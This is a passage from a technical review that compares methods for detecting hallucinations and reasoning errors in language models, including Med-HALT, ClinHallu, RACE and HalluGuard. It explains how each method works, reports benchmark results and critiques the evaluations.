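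Prasad and colleagues used informativeness and correctness scores to choose among 20 sampled solutions to each mathematics problem, and using both scores worked better than using either alone. Accuracy was 17.3% when the model took the most likely word at each step. It rose to 18.7% when solutions were chosen by informativeness, 19.6% by correctness and 20.5% by both.

ReCEval scores validity and usefulness separately, and Wu and colleagues do the same for truth and usefulness. Separating truth from validity would require combining the Knowledge Index with something like ReCEval's correctness score. This would be difficult in medicine, because ReCEval assumes that the question or the trace states the knowledge needed for each inference. Clinical inferences often depend heavily on unstated knowledge, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that ReCEval may not suit inferences of this kind.

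### Separate tests for reasoning and memory

Researchers can also study knowledge and reasoning by giving a model different tasks for each. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, built three tests of reasoning, mostly from medical examinations in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States:

- In the false confidence test, the model gets a question with a randomly suggested answer. It has to judge whether the answer is right and explain why.
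- In the "none of the above" test, that phrase replaces the correct option.
- In the fake questions test, the model has to recognise that a question is nonsensical.

The first two tests have 18,866 questions each, and the third has 1,858. Four memory tests use 4,916 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. The model has to produce an article's title from its PubMed number or link, or its link from the title or abstract.

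A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, as in many medical examinations, so a model that is right a fifth of the time scores zero overall. The table instead shows plain accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | False confidence | Fake questions | None of the above | Reasoning average | Memory average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 42.2 | 97.3 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 8.0 |
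| Falcon 40B | 18.7 | 99.9 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.2 | 71.6 | 27.6 | 44.5 | 20.0 |
| MPT 7B | 0.9 | 48.5 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 25.1 |

The two averages rank the models very differently, which a single average would not show. Llama-2 70B was the best of the twelve models at reasoning, but MPT 7B was three times as accurate as Llama-2 70B on memory.

The memory results look unreliable, however. An accuracy of exactly 40.46% appears seven times, across four models and three tests, which would be unlikely if the models were recalling articles. It may be the score a model gets by giving the same response every time, such as that the article doesn't exist.

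The tests don't isolate the two abilities very well either. A model has to know the medicine to see that none of the listed options is correct, and Pal and colleagues classify some of the exam questions as "factual", meaning they require direct recall. And a model could know a lot about drug interactions and still be unable to match an eight-digit number to an article.

Even perfect tests of this kind would only describe a model's overall performance. If Llama-2 70B tells a user to take the wrong dose of a drug, its low memory score makes a factual error seem more likely, but it may have recalled the right dose per kilogram and multiplied it incorrectly. The test scores are averages over other questions, so they can't show which happened. Researchers who later ran newer models on Med-HALT also had doctors read individual answers about published clinical cases and label the type of each error.

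*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* has a model answer each question twice, first quickly and then with deliberate reasoning. The quick answer is supposed to reflect knowledge, and any change after deliberation is supposed to reflect reasoning. Across 15 models and three datasets, deliberation helped in domains that rely on reasoning, such as mathematics, and could do harm in domains that rely on knowledge. The comparison can show that reasoning changed an answer, but not which step was at fault. A quick answer may also involve reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

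### Replacing part of an answer

In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks such as Med-HALT for judging only the final output. Their own benchmark has 7,031 questions about medical images, which a model must answer in three stages. For example, the model might observe that the fluid in a brain scan is bright, recall that fluid looks bright in one type of MRI scan (T2-weighted) and dark in another (T1-weighted), and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted. Each question includes a reference version of each stage.

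Yang and colleagues first compare the model's description of the image with the reference. They then replace that description with the reference, have the model continue, and judge the knowledge it recalls. Finally, they replace both the description and the knowledge, and judge only the reasoning. An early mistake therefore can't be counted again at a later stage. The table shows the percentage of questions with an error at each stage, averaged over four datasets.

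| Model | Answer accuracy | Image errors | Knowledge errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1 | 41.9 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9 | 45.6 | 26.6 | 6.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2 | 51.1 | 33.4 | 30.5 |

InternVL3.5-8B and MedGemma-4B have almost the same accuracy, but MedGemma makes more than four times as many reasoning errors. Its reasoning error rate ranges from 13.6% on one dataset to 61.7% on the hardest. For all eleven models in the study, image errors were the most common on average and reasoning errors the least common. Yang and colleagues judged reasoning when the models had correct premises to work from, so these rates don't show how often reasoning was at fault in the original answers.

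The reference versions may also contain errors. A language model wrote them, and another from the same family checked only that each had the right format and supported the correct answer. A reference with a false fact or a weak inference could pass that check, and a model that avoided the mistake might then be marked wrong.

Replacing a model's knowledge with correct knowledge makes it possible to diagnose a single wrong answer. If the model then gets the question right, missing or false knowledge probably caused the error. But this requires a reference trace and a known correct answer, which nobody has when a patient asks a new question.

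## Adding a check of the reasoning to a detector that reads the answer

Some detectors need neither a reference trace nor a known correct answer. SelfCheckGPT, one of the best known, checks sample consistency by measuring how much a model's other answers to the same question disagree with its main one.

Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) tested this idea in *SelfCheckAgent*, which combined three detectors, using biographies and answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In a later version, renamed *SelfCheck-Eval*, they conclude that detectors that do well on the biographies struggle with the mathematics. The weakness persisted with fine-tuned natural language inference models, preference learning (training on pairs of better and worse outputs) and process supervision (training on labels for individual steps).

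Scores on the AIME answers are easy to misread because only 137 of the 998 answers are accurate. Muhammed and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores about 86% for finding inaccurate answers and 14% for finding accurate ones, matching each class's share of the answers. A detector could therefore score close to 90% for finding inaccurate answers and be barely better than guessing. With AUROC, guessing scores about 50% regardless of how many answers are accurate.

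Comparing samples can fail on mathematics in two opposite ways. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree and the mistake goes undetected. If it solves a hard problem only occasionally, most of the other samples contradict its one correct answer, which then looks like a hallucination. With 14% of answers correct, the second failure could be common. In both cases the reasoning steps might contain evidence that the final answers lack, and several researchers have tried to add that evidence to the detector.

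### How RACE scores an answer

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed a detector called RACE for reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. In their opening example, the question is where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. A model answers four times, and three of the answers are New York City. But the traces name four different companies: Smith & Nance, a firm that became part of Ogilvy, Smithson's Insurance and Smith Barney. The answer is wrong, but a detector that compares only the answers would rate them as mostly consistent.

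The starting point for RACE is a formula for the total uncertainty about the reasoning R and the answer A, given the question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

H is entropy, which is zero when there is only one possible outcome and grows as more outcomes become likely. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to name Ogilvy or Smith Barney in its reasoning, and equally likely to answer New York or Washington. The reasoning and the answer then each have one bit of entropy. If the company determines the city, the mutual information is also one bit, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the city has nothing to do with the company, the mutual information is zero and the total is 2.

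RACE doesn't calculate these quantities directly. A language model with 8 billion parameters first condenses each trace to the few steps that lead to its answer. RACE then computes four signals, each of which rises with the risk of hallucination:

- Reasoning consistency measures how strongly the sampled traces contradict the steps of the main one.
- Answer uncertainty comes from SINdex, an existing detector that groups answers with similar meanings. It calculates the entropy of the group sizes, after shrinking groups whose members are less alike.
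- Reasoning–answer fit measures how uncertain a language model is, on average, when it has to produce the sampled answers after reading the main condensed trace.
- Internal coherence is the share of named entities (people, places, companies and so on) in the full trace that are missing from the condensed one.

The formula for reasoning consistency is

S = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/N) Σᵢ δ(cⱼ, Cᵢ)

where cⱼ is step j of the main condensed trace, Cᵢ is one of N sampled traces, and δ is the probability, according to a natural language inference model, that the two contradict each other. The weights wⱼ add up to 1. They depend on attention, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one, so a step counts for more if it has more influence on the answer.

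Suppose the Smith & Nance trace is the main one. The table gives invented probabilities of contradiction with the other three.

| Step in the main trace | Weight | Ogilvy | Smithson's | Smith Barney | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is Smith & Nance. | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Its headquarters are in New York City. | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |

The result is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.69. The second step alone would have given 0.37, so the disagreement about the company nearly doubles the score.

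RACE adds the four signals with equal weight to get a single hallucination score. The sum follows the entropy formula only loosely, since the formula has no term for internal coherence. It also counts H(A | Q) twice. Wang and colleagues treat the third signal, uncertainty about the answer after reading the reasoning, as an estimate of −I, but that uncertainty is H(A | Q) − I, and the answer uncertainty signal already contributes H(A | Q).

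None of the four signals tests whether a step follows from the ones before it. If a model gave the lungs answer every time, the traces wouldn't contradict one another, the answers would agree, the text would lead smoothly to "whales are mammals", and condensing such a short argument would remove little. RACE would therefore give the answer a very low score. Wang and colleagues' "reasoning consistency" is sample consistency applied to traces instead of answers. Internal coherence is even less a test of logic. A trace that considers four companies and correctly rules out three could score 0.75 on it, while one that jumps to the wrong company scores 0.

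### How much the traces add

Wang and colleagues tested RACE on four collections of factual questions, with seven reasoning models and five extra samples per question. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each final answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over the seven models.

| Detector | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
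|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, answers only | 70.5 | 75.1 | 67.7 | 62.8 |
| SINdex, answers only | 75.6 | 82.4 | 70.3 | 76.9 |
| Contradictions between full traces only | 60.5 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.4 |
| RACE with full traces | 76.2 | 82.1 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| RACE with condensed traces | 78.6 | 85.5 | 75.6 | 79.6 |

RACE scored about 3 to 5 points higher than SINdex, which supplies its answer signal. RACE had the best score in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 77.4 and semantic entropy, an older way of measuring disagreement between answers, scored 80.3. But for DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model, the gain over SINdex was below 2 points on three of the four datasets.

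With full traces, RACE did slightly better than SINdex on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two, so the reasoning helped only after a language model had condensed it. Wang and colleagues also tried adding contradictions between full traces to the SINdex score. For one 14-billion-parameter model, this cut AUROC on SQuAD from 73.8 to 58.1. Long traces contain many abandoned ideas, and two traces can contradict each other about ideas that neither used.

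A further comparison suggests that the written reasoning does matter. When Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary language model, wrote out its steps, RACE beat the best other detector by 1.6 to 2.7 points. When the same model answered directly, RACE led by about a point on three datasets and came third on SQuAD, behind semantic entropy and SINdex.

Wang and colleagues then tested RACE on HotpotQA with each signal removed in turn and with each signal alone. The results are averages over five models, for which the full RACE score was 79.0.

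| Signal | Used alone | RACE without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | 77.3 | 76.4 |
| Answer uncertainty | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Reasoning–answer fit | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Internal coherence | 55.5 | 78.7 |

Of the four signals, reasoning consistency contributes the most. It beats answer uncertainty when each is used alone, though the two overlap because a condensed trace probably ends by stating the answer. Internal coherence is only a little better than guessing, and leaving it out lowers the score by 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. For one of the five models, reasoning consistency alone (79.8) did as well as all four signals together (79.7), although Wang and colleagues conclude that the signals complement one another.

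Adding the three reasoning signals to SelfCheckGPT raised its average AUROC on HotpotQA from 70.6 to 78.3, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence that the signals can improve other detectors. But the signals alone scored 78.0, so SelfCheckGPT added only 0.3 points.

Equal weights aren't the best choice either. When Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on a fifth of the data, AUROC on the rest rose by 0.4 to 4.5 points in four tests. The best weight for answer uncertainty was 3% to 13% of the total. That small weight may just correct for a difference in scale, because answer uncertainty is an entropy and can exceed 1, while two of the other signals can't, so it doesn't show that the signal is unimportant.

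Checking the reasoning adds little time if a system is already taking samples. For one 8-billion-parameter model, generating a single answer took 30.9 seconds on average, or 43.3 seconds with its samples. Condensing and scoring the traces added 2.9 seconds. The effect on false alarms is unknown, because AUROC covers all thresholds and Wang and colleagues don't propose a specific one.

### Removing noisy steps

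*Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) shortens long traces by deleting steps instead of condensing them. It distinguishes irrelevant steps, which contribute nothing specific to the problem, from repetitive ones, whose content a later step covers. A model's confidence in a step doesn't reveal either kind, because the confidence scores of these steps overlap heavily with those of informative ones.

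Attention is more useful. In annotated solutions to AIME problems, informative steps received an average attention of 0.0065 from the end of the final answer, compared with 0.0033 for repetitive steps and 0.0021 for irrelevant ones. Fang and colleagues use these values to train a small network that places informative steps close together and noisy ones far apart. In a new trace, a program deletes the most isolated steps, and an existing detector judges the rest.

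On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the AUROC of a classifier trained on a model's internal states from 80.4 to 86.4. A similar method that needs no labels improved from 68.6 to 87.3. Deleting steps at random made both worse. The classifier did best when the program deleted 70% of the steps, so most of a trace seems useless for predicting whether its answer is right.

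But these deletions may hide reasoning errors. A false or invalid step that had little influence on the answer receives little attention, so the program may remove it before any detector reads the trace. This is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but someone who wants to rely on the argument needs those steps checked too.

Fang and colleagues also tested RACE independently, including on mathematics and programming, which Wang and colleagues left out. With Qwen3-8B, RACE scored 80.8 on TruthfulQA, 74.6 on questions that link several facts, 77.1 on programming and 70.6 on mathematics. SelfCheckGPT scored between 47 and 53 on all four, so looking at the reasoning clearly helped. On mathematics, though, RACE did worse than asking the model how likely its answer was to be true, which scored 75.2.

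With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, RACE scored only 59 to 65. A simple comparison of the answers' wording scored higher on mathematics (66.3 against 62.6), and SelfCheckGPT scored higher on programming (63.3 against 59.0). Wang and colleagues had reported 78.6 for RACE with the same model on HotpotQA, while Fang and colleagues found 64.6 on a mixture of HotpotQA and similar collections. SelfCheckGPT's score was also about 20 points lower in Fang and colleagues' test, so the different questions or set-up must account for much of the drop.

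### Combining activations with written reasoning

A detector can also look for signs of error in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that such detectors are good at finding factual errors but poor at finding logical ones, because a model can be confident in a flawed argument. They say detectors that check the written reasoning have the opposite weakness, because a coherent argument can start from a false premise. They call this the "Detection Dilemma".

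Their own detector combines both kinds of evidence. It needs three outputs from the model for each question:

1. The model answers directly, without writing out any reasoning.
2. It answers again, this time step by step.
3. It receives its direct answer and infers what question would have led to it.

The third output tests whether the answer fits the question. If someone asks how many people live in Texas and the model replies with facts about the state's climate, the question inferred from the answer will be about climate. This test doesn't directly detect factual or reasoning errors, because an on-topic answer can still be false or badly argued.

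A program splits the step-by-step answer into short units, at words such as "therefore" and "because" and at points where a new fact enters. A small neural network turns the sequence of units into one list of numbers. A second network compares the model's representations of the question, the direct answer and the inferred question. Its output sets a gate, a value that determines how much influence the written reasoning has. The detector then compares the two kinds of evidence and returns one verdict.

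The gate lets the detector give less weight to reasoning that appears unreliable from the activations. This could make reasoning errors harder to detect, because the detector may discount a bad argument when it should examine it more closely.

Song and colleagues tested two models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). SAPLMA and HaloScope use activations, V-STaR checks written reasoning, and SelfCheckGPT compares samples. The scores are AUROC percentages.

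| Model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelfCheckGPT | 55.08 | 74.65 | 67.98 |
| | SAPLMA | 59.66 | 62.36 | 59.72 |
| | HaloScope | 79.31 | 81.52 | 70.36 |
| | V-STaR | 63.91 | 71.09 | 76.55 |
| | Combined | 84.03 | 85.68 | 79.15 |
| Llama2-7B | SelfCheckGPT | 52.95 | 73.22 | 62.36 |
| | SAPLMA | 57.41 | 60.32 | 58.64 |
| | HaloScope | 78.64 | 77.40 | 65.79 |
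| | V-STaR | 61.28 | 68.83 | 74.38 |
| | Combined | 82.42 | 79.46 | 76.83 |

HaloScope and V-STaR show the expected pattern. With Qwen2.5-7B, HaloScope is 15 points better on TruthfulQA and V-STaR is 6 points better on GSM8K. But SAPLMA, which also reads activations, does about equally badly on both. The evidence for the dilemma therefore comes from only one detector of each kind. Even for HaloScope, the pattern depends on the model. In Fang and colleagues' tests, HaloScope did better on TruthfulQA than on mathematics with Qwen3-8B (67.2 against 61.4), but worse with the DeepSeek model (54.2 against 64.2).

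The combined detector has the highest score in every column. It leads the better of HaloScope and V-STaR by 2.6 to 4.7 points for Qwen and 2.1 to 3.8 for Llama. Comparing it with the better detector is fairer than citing its 20-point lead over V-STaR on TruthfulQA, because a user who knew the subject of a question could pick the better detector. Song and colleagues give a margin of 1 to 2.5 points around each score, and the resulting ranges overlap in four of the six comparisons.

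In the ablation, removing any one of the activations, the written reasoning or the inferred question lowered the score. On TruthfulQA, the full detector scored 4.12 points higher than the best component, so that component scored about 79.9. Two detectors that make somewhat different mistakes usually do better together than either does alone, so this gain doesn't by itself show the strong synergy that Song and colleagues describe. Synergy would mean that the combination gains more than its parts contribute separately. Comparing the full detector with a plain sum of HaloScope's and V-STaR's scores would have shown whether the elaborate fusion is necessary.

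One of their examples also fits the dilemma badly. A model answers that everyone in Ireland speaks Irish. Its step-by-step answer mentions that Ireland has two official languages and that English is widely spoken, and the detector gives these phrases a lot of attention. The written reasoning exposed the factual error by supplying the right facts, which it could do even if none of its steps were logically valid.

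### What these scores can show about reasoning errors

Song and colleagues use GSM8K to represent logical errors and TruthfulQA to represent factual ones. Yet a model can get a school mathematics problem wrong by misreading a number, which is a factual error, and it can repeat a misconception because of a bad inference, which is a logical one. The two datasets also differ in length, subject and style, so a detector may do better on GSM8K because it suits mathematics rather than because it suits logical errors. Without labels for each error, nobody can tell whether a difference in performance comes from the kind of error or from the dataset.

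RACE's tests are even less informative about reasoning errors, because all four of its datasets ask for facts. Wang and colleagues aim to detect factual hallucination in the final answer, so they use the reasoning only as evidence about the answer. If a model named the wrong company in its reasoning but still gave the right city, its answer would count as correct. A high RACE score would then count as a false alarm, even though the reasoning contains a real mistake. The same would happen with Fang and colleagues' labels, which also record only whether the final answer is right.

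A detector trained on these labels learns to ignore bad reasoning whenever the answer is correct. Correct answers with bad reasoning are common in hard mathematics, as the ProcessBench figures showed.

The labels came largely from language models. Comparing an answer with a reference, as Qwen2.5-32B did for RACE, is a fairly easy task. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label each answer independently, and human experts decided the cases where the two models disagreed. This removes many errors, but if both models accepted the same false answer, no person would have checked it. A detector prone to the same mistakes would then be scored as correct when it made them.

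Most of the models in these tests are also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama2 dates from 2023. Stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to find from disagreement between samples. DeepSeek-R1 is the only large model tested, and RACE's modest gains on it are the best available hint of how well the method would work on stronger models.

### Reporting two scores

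Both detectors calculate separate evidence about the answer and the reasoning, then merge it. *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task* describes another detector that does this, ConfFuse, which computes a weighted combination of a confidence score for the whole chain of reasoning and the lowest score of any single step. A user could use the lowest score to find the step to check, but the combined score doesn't identify a step.

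RACE loses information in the same way. In this table, with invented values, two answers to the Robert Smith question have the same total.

| | Answer uncertainty | Fit | Reasoning consistency | Internal coherence | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, same city | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Same company, different cities | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

With the first answer, a user should find out which company Robert Smith founded. With the second, the company is probably settled and the user should look up its headquarters. RACE has already computed the four values, so displaying them would require no further computation. They would show where the model is uncertain, but they wouldn't separate factual errors from reasoning errors, since both problems here are about facts.

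Keeping HaloScope's and V-STaR's scores separate would come closer to that. A user could begin by rereading the steps if only V-STaR raised an alarm, or by looking up the facts if only HaloScope did. The user could also set a different threshold for each score, such as a strict one for logic in a mathematical proof and a lenient one in a casual summary. Most importantly, the user could still be warned about the reasoning when the answer is right. A fused detector has to give one verdict in that case, and its training labels bias it towards "sound".

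Using two scores would also have improved the experiments. If every answer had both scores, Song and colleagues could have counted the wrong answers that only V-STaR catches and the sound answers that only V-STaR wrongly flags.

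## Separating bias from instability inside the model

*HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into two types, whereas RACE divides the evidence about an answer into several signals. It calls a hallucination data-driven if it comes from knowledge that training left flawed or missing, and reasoning-driven if it comes from a failure while the model is writing, such as a logical inconsistency. The paper's mathematics actually separates mistakes that a model makes consistently from mistakes that vary between attempts, although the two definitions sound like factual errors and reasoning errors.

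### Splitting the distance to the correct answer

Zeng and colleagues treat meanings as points in space. An encoder turns each text into an embedding, so the correct answer has a position u* and the model's output has a position u. Models choose their words partly at random, so one question can lead to outputs at many positions. If m is the average of those positions, then

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − m‖ + ‖u − m‖

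The left side is the distance between the correct meaning and the meaning the model produced. On the right, the data-driven part is the distance from the correct meaning to the average output, and the reasoning-driven part is the distance from the average output to this particular output.

This is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. On a number line, u* − u equals (u* − m) + (m − u), and the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its parts. The inequality holds for any m, so by itself it isn't evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

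Suppose the correct meaning is at 10, and the model's output is at 4 half the time and at 10 the other half. The average is 7.

| Output | Distance from correct | Data-driven part | Reasoning-driven part | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The output at 10 is exactly right, but it has the same two parts as the wrong output. Its deviation from the average cancels the average's error, and the inequality does not account for this cancellation.

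The split is exact only for squared distances averaged over many outputs. Here the average squared error is (36 + 0) ÷ 2 = 18, which equals the squared bias (3²) plus the variance (3²). Bias is the error of the average output, and variance is the scatter around that average. Statisticians call this split the bias–variance decomposition, and Zeng and colleagues use the same name for this step in their proof.

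### What makes each part grow

For the data-driven part, Zeng and colleagues derive an upper limit by taking the distance from u* to the nearest meaning the model can express and multiplying it by a factor. The factor is larger for bigger models and longer prompts, and when the training data match the task poorly. (The paper uses one symbol both for the whole embedding space and for the part that the model can reach. The limit makes sense only for the reachable part, because the whole space contains u*, so the nearest point would be u* itself and the limit would be zero.)

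For the reasoning-driven part, the limit is

N × exp(−Nε²/C) × α(e^(βT) − 1)

where T is the length of the output, β is how fast a disturbance grows at each step, N is the number of sampled outputs, and ε, C and α are constants or tolerances. It grows exponentially with length, which fits the idea that an early mistake snowballs. The presence of N is odd, because drawing more samples doesn't change how far one particular output is from the average.

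The evidence for this growth pattern is weak. To check the bound, Zeng and colleagues created test data by adding a little random noise to the bound's own two components, so the data had the predicted shape from the start.

### The kernel, the Jacobian and the condition number

Nobody can compute the bound for a new question, because it depends on the correct answer and on quantities that require too much computation for a large model. Zeng and colleagues replace the bound with a score based on three mathematical tools.

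The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training a network on one input would affect its output for another. For each input, one can calculate how much the output would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. This gives two lists of numbers, and the kernel multiplies them item by item and adds up the products. The matrix K holds the kernel's values for every pair in a set of inputs.

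A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Each step of the model's writing has its own Jacobian, and σ_max is the most that any step can magnify a small disturbance. If σ_max is 1.1, a disturbance could grow to about 117 times its original size over 50 steps. If σ_max is 0.9, the disturbance shrinks to about half a percent of its original size over those 50 steps.

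The condition number κ describes how unevenly a matrix stretches space. It is the largest stretching factor divided by the smallest. When κ is large, small changes in the data can greatly change the result of a calculation that uses the matrix.

The score is

HalluGuard = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

The determinant, det(K), is the product of all the stretching factors. It represents the data-driven part, and Zeng and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well the model's internal representations can capture the task. The other two terms represent the reasoning-driven part. Of these, log σ_max measures how quickly disturbances grow, and −log κ² penalizes instability.

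The score is practical because it doesn't use the correct answer. But bias is the distance from the truth, which can't be measured from the model's outputs alone. If a model's outputs always fall at 7, they look the same whether the correct position is 7 or 10.

In practice, the model writes ten answers to the question. HalluGuard takes the internal representation of each answer's last token from the middle layer of the network, clips extreme values, and builds the matrix from the results. Small additional layers, trained without hallucination labels, make the values comparable between models. After sampling, these steps take less than a millisecond, which is far too short to compute how billions of parameters affect each output. HalluGuard therefore seems to build the matrix by comparing the representations directly, which considerably simplifies the kernel in the theory.

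How HalluGuard obtains σ_max is less clear. Zeng and colleagues call the Jacobians intractable for models with billions of parameters, yet they recommend using either the largest Jacobian size or an average in practice.

### Do the signs agree?

A measure of risk should move in the same direction whenever any source of risk increases. On the Hugging Face page for *HalluGuard* (2026), Zeng says that a higher score means a lower risk of hallucination. The table compares this reading with the paper's description of each quantity.

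| Quantity | What a larger value means in the theory | Effect on the score | Fits "higher is safer"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| det(K) | better representations, less risk | raises it | yes |
| σ_max | faster growth of errors, more risk | raises it | no |
| κ | less stability, more risk | lowers it | yes |

σ_max and κ both represent instability, but they have opposite signs in the formula. Treating a higher score as riskier would therefore correct the direction for σ_max but make it wrong for κ.

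In the main text, the limit on the model's approximation error falls as det(K) rises, but in the corresponding theorem in the appendix, the limit rises with det(K).

A simplified example suggests another reading. It has two sampled answers, each represented by a vector of length 1, and K contains only the similarities between them, without the extra layers.

| | Similarity | det(K) | κ | log κ² |
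|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | 0.9 | 0.19 | 19 | 5.89 |
| Answers differ | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 0.40 |

If σ_max is the same in both cases, the answers that differ score 6.29 higher. Under Zeng's explanation, disagreement would then be a sign of safety. SelfCheckGPT and RACE are based on the opposite assumption, which Zeng and colleagues also make when they describe diverging outputs as a sign of unstable reasoning.

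If a higher score means more risk, however, all the terms in this example move the score in the same direction. Disagreement raises the determinant and lowers κ, and both changes raise the score, as does a larger σ_max. This could explain how the score detects hallucinations despite the contradictions in its theory. But det(K), which is meant to measure bias, would then be another measure of variation between samples. The trained layers may change these relationships, so we can't tell from this example how the full detector behaves.

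### Results on ten benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues tested HalluGuard on ten benchmarks. Four test question answering with reference material (RAGTruth, NQ-Open, HotpotQA and SQuAD), three test reasoning (GSM8K, MATH-500 and BBH), and three test instruction-following or resistance to misleading questions (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and Natural). The researchers used nine models, from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to Llama2 (70 billion), and compared HalluGuard with eleven other detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, FActScore and RACE.

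The best AUROC scores they highlight are 84.59 on RAGTruth, 81.76 on MATH-500 and 77.05 on TruthfulQA, as percentages. (The results table labels the mathematics rows BBH, although the text gives them as MATH-500.)

These scores depend heavily on whether the researchers used ROUGE or a language model judge to decide which answers were faulty. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. The table compares HalluGuard with Inside on RAGTruth. Inside analyses how a model's internal representations vary, and it was the strongest of the other detectors in every column.

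| Model | HalluGuard, ROUGE | Inside, ROUGE | HalluGuard, judge | Inside, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.51 | 73.42 | 62.40 | 61.99 |
| OPT-6.7B | 80.13 | 79.49 | 71.01 | 66.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.31 | 75.32 | 64.89 | 64.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.59 | 77.72 | 71.82 | 66.05 |

HalluGuard scores highest in all eight comparisons, but by less than a point in three of them. Its scores are 9 to 17 points lower with the judge's labels than with ROUGE labels. On GSM8K, its AUROC across four Llama models was 75–79 with ROUGE labels and 60–64 with the judge's. Word overlap, which ROUGE measures, is a poor way to label math answers because a solution with one wrong number can share almost all its words with the correct one.

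HalluGuard's detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate are hard to trust because they differ between two tables. With GPT-2 on RAGTruth, HalluGuard catches 64.86% of hallucinations in one table and 74.86% in the other, when it wrongly flags 10% of sound answers in both. For Mistral-7B, the two figures are 69.44% and 79.44%.

HalluGuard's detection rate with QwQ-32B on GSM8K is also hard to reconcile with its AUROC. It reportedly catches 78.91% of hallucinations at a 10% false alarm rate. A detector that did this and ranked all the remaining answers at random would have an AUROC of about 86, but the paper reports 75.81. To get 75.81, HalluGuard would have to rank the remaining answers much worse than chance.

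Zeng and colleagues also used detectors to guide a model as it wrote, by keeping the partial solutions with the best scores. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.0% with HalluGuard and to 78.0% with the best alternative. On Natural, it rose from 55.2% to 71.0% with HalluGuard, but every other detector reached at least 65.7%. Most of the gain on Natural therefore came from using a detector to choose among partial solutions, rather than from using HalluGuard specifically.

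### Comparing the terms with the sum

To show that the two parts of the score capture different failures, Zeng and colleagues report a correlation for each part on three benchmarks.

| Part of the score | SQuAD | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| det(K) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| log σ_max − log κ² | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The pattern would be expected if det(K) tracked factual problems and the other part tracked reasoning problems. But the paper describes these as correlations between the proxies and "task families", which leaves unclear what variable each proxy was correlated with. An appendix refers to correlation with detection performance. Either way, the researchers didn't compare the parts with labels for individual errors, so, as in Song and colleagues' tests, the pattern could reflect other differences between the benchmarks, such as answer length.

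Zeng and colleagues also treat the pattern as proof that the two parts are independent. To show independence, they would need to check how strongly the parts correlate. Both parts depend on the same matrix, through det(K) and κ, and they change together in the two-answer example.

Zeng and colleagues plot each part of the score separately against the hallucination rate, and find that det(K) follows the trend on SQuAD and the other part follows it on MATH-500. They don't compare the AUROC of each part with that of the sum, so it's unknown how much adding the parts helps.

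Removing −log κ² from the score on MATH-500 lowered its correlation with the target from 0.985 to 0.890 and raised its mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.038. This supports keeping the term, but the test compares two versions of the reasoning-driven part rather than one part alone against both parts together.

Another experiment suggests that much of the score's success doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. Zeng and colleagues replaced the model's representations with embeddings from BERT, a separate and much smaller language model. AUROC fell by about 3 points on RAGTruth and 5 to 6 on GSM8K. With QwQ-32B on RAGTruth, the BERT version still scored 81.44, higher than all eleven competing detectors. The researchers conclude that the gain doesn't come from surface similarity between outputs. The drop shows that the model's representations help. But BERT has no access to what the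 model learned in training or how it amplifies disturbances, so most of the performance probably comes from comparing the samples' text.

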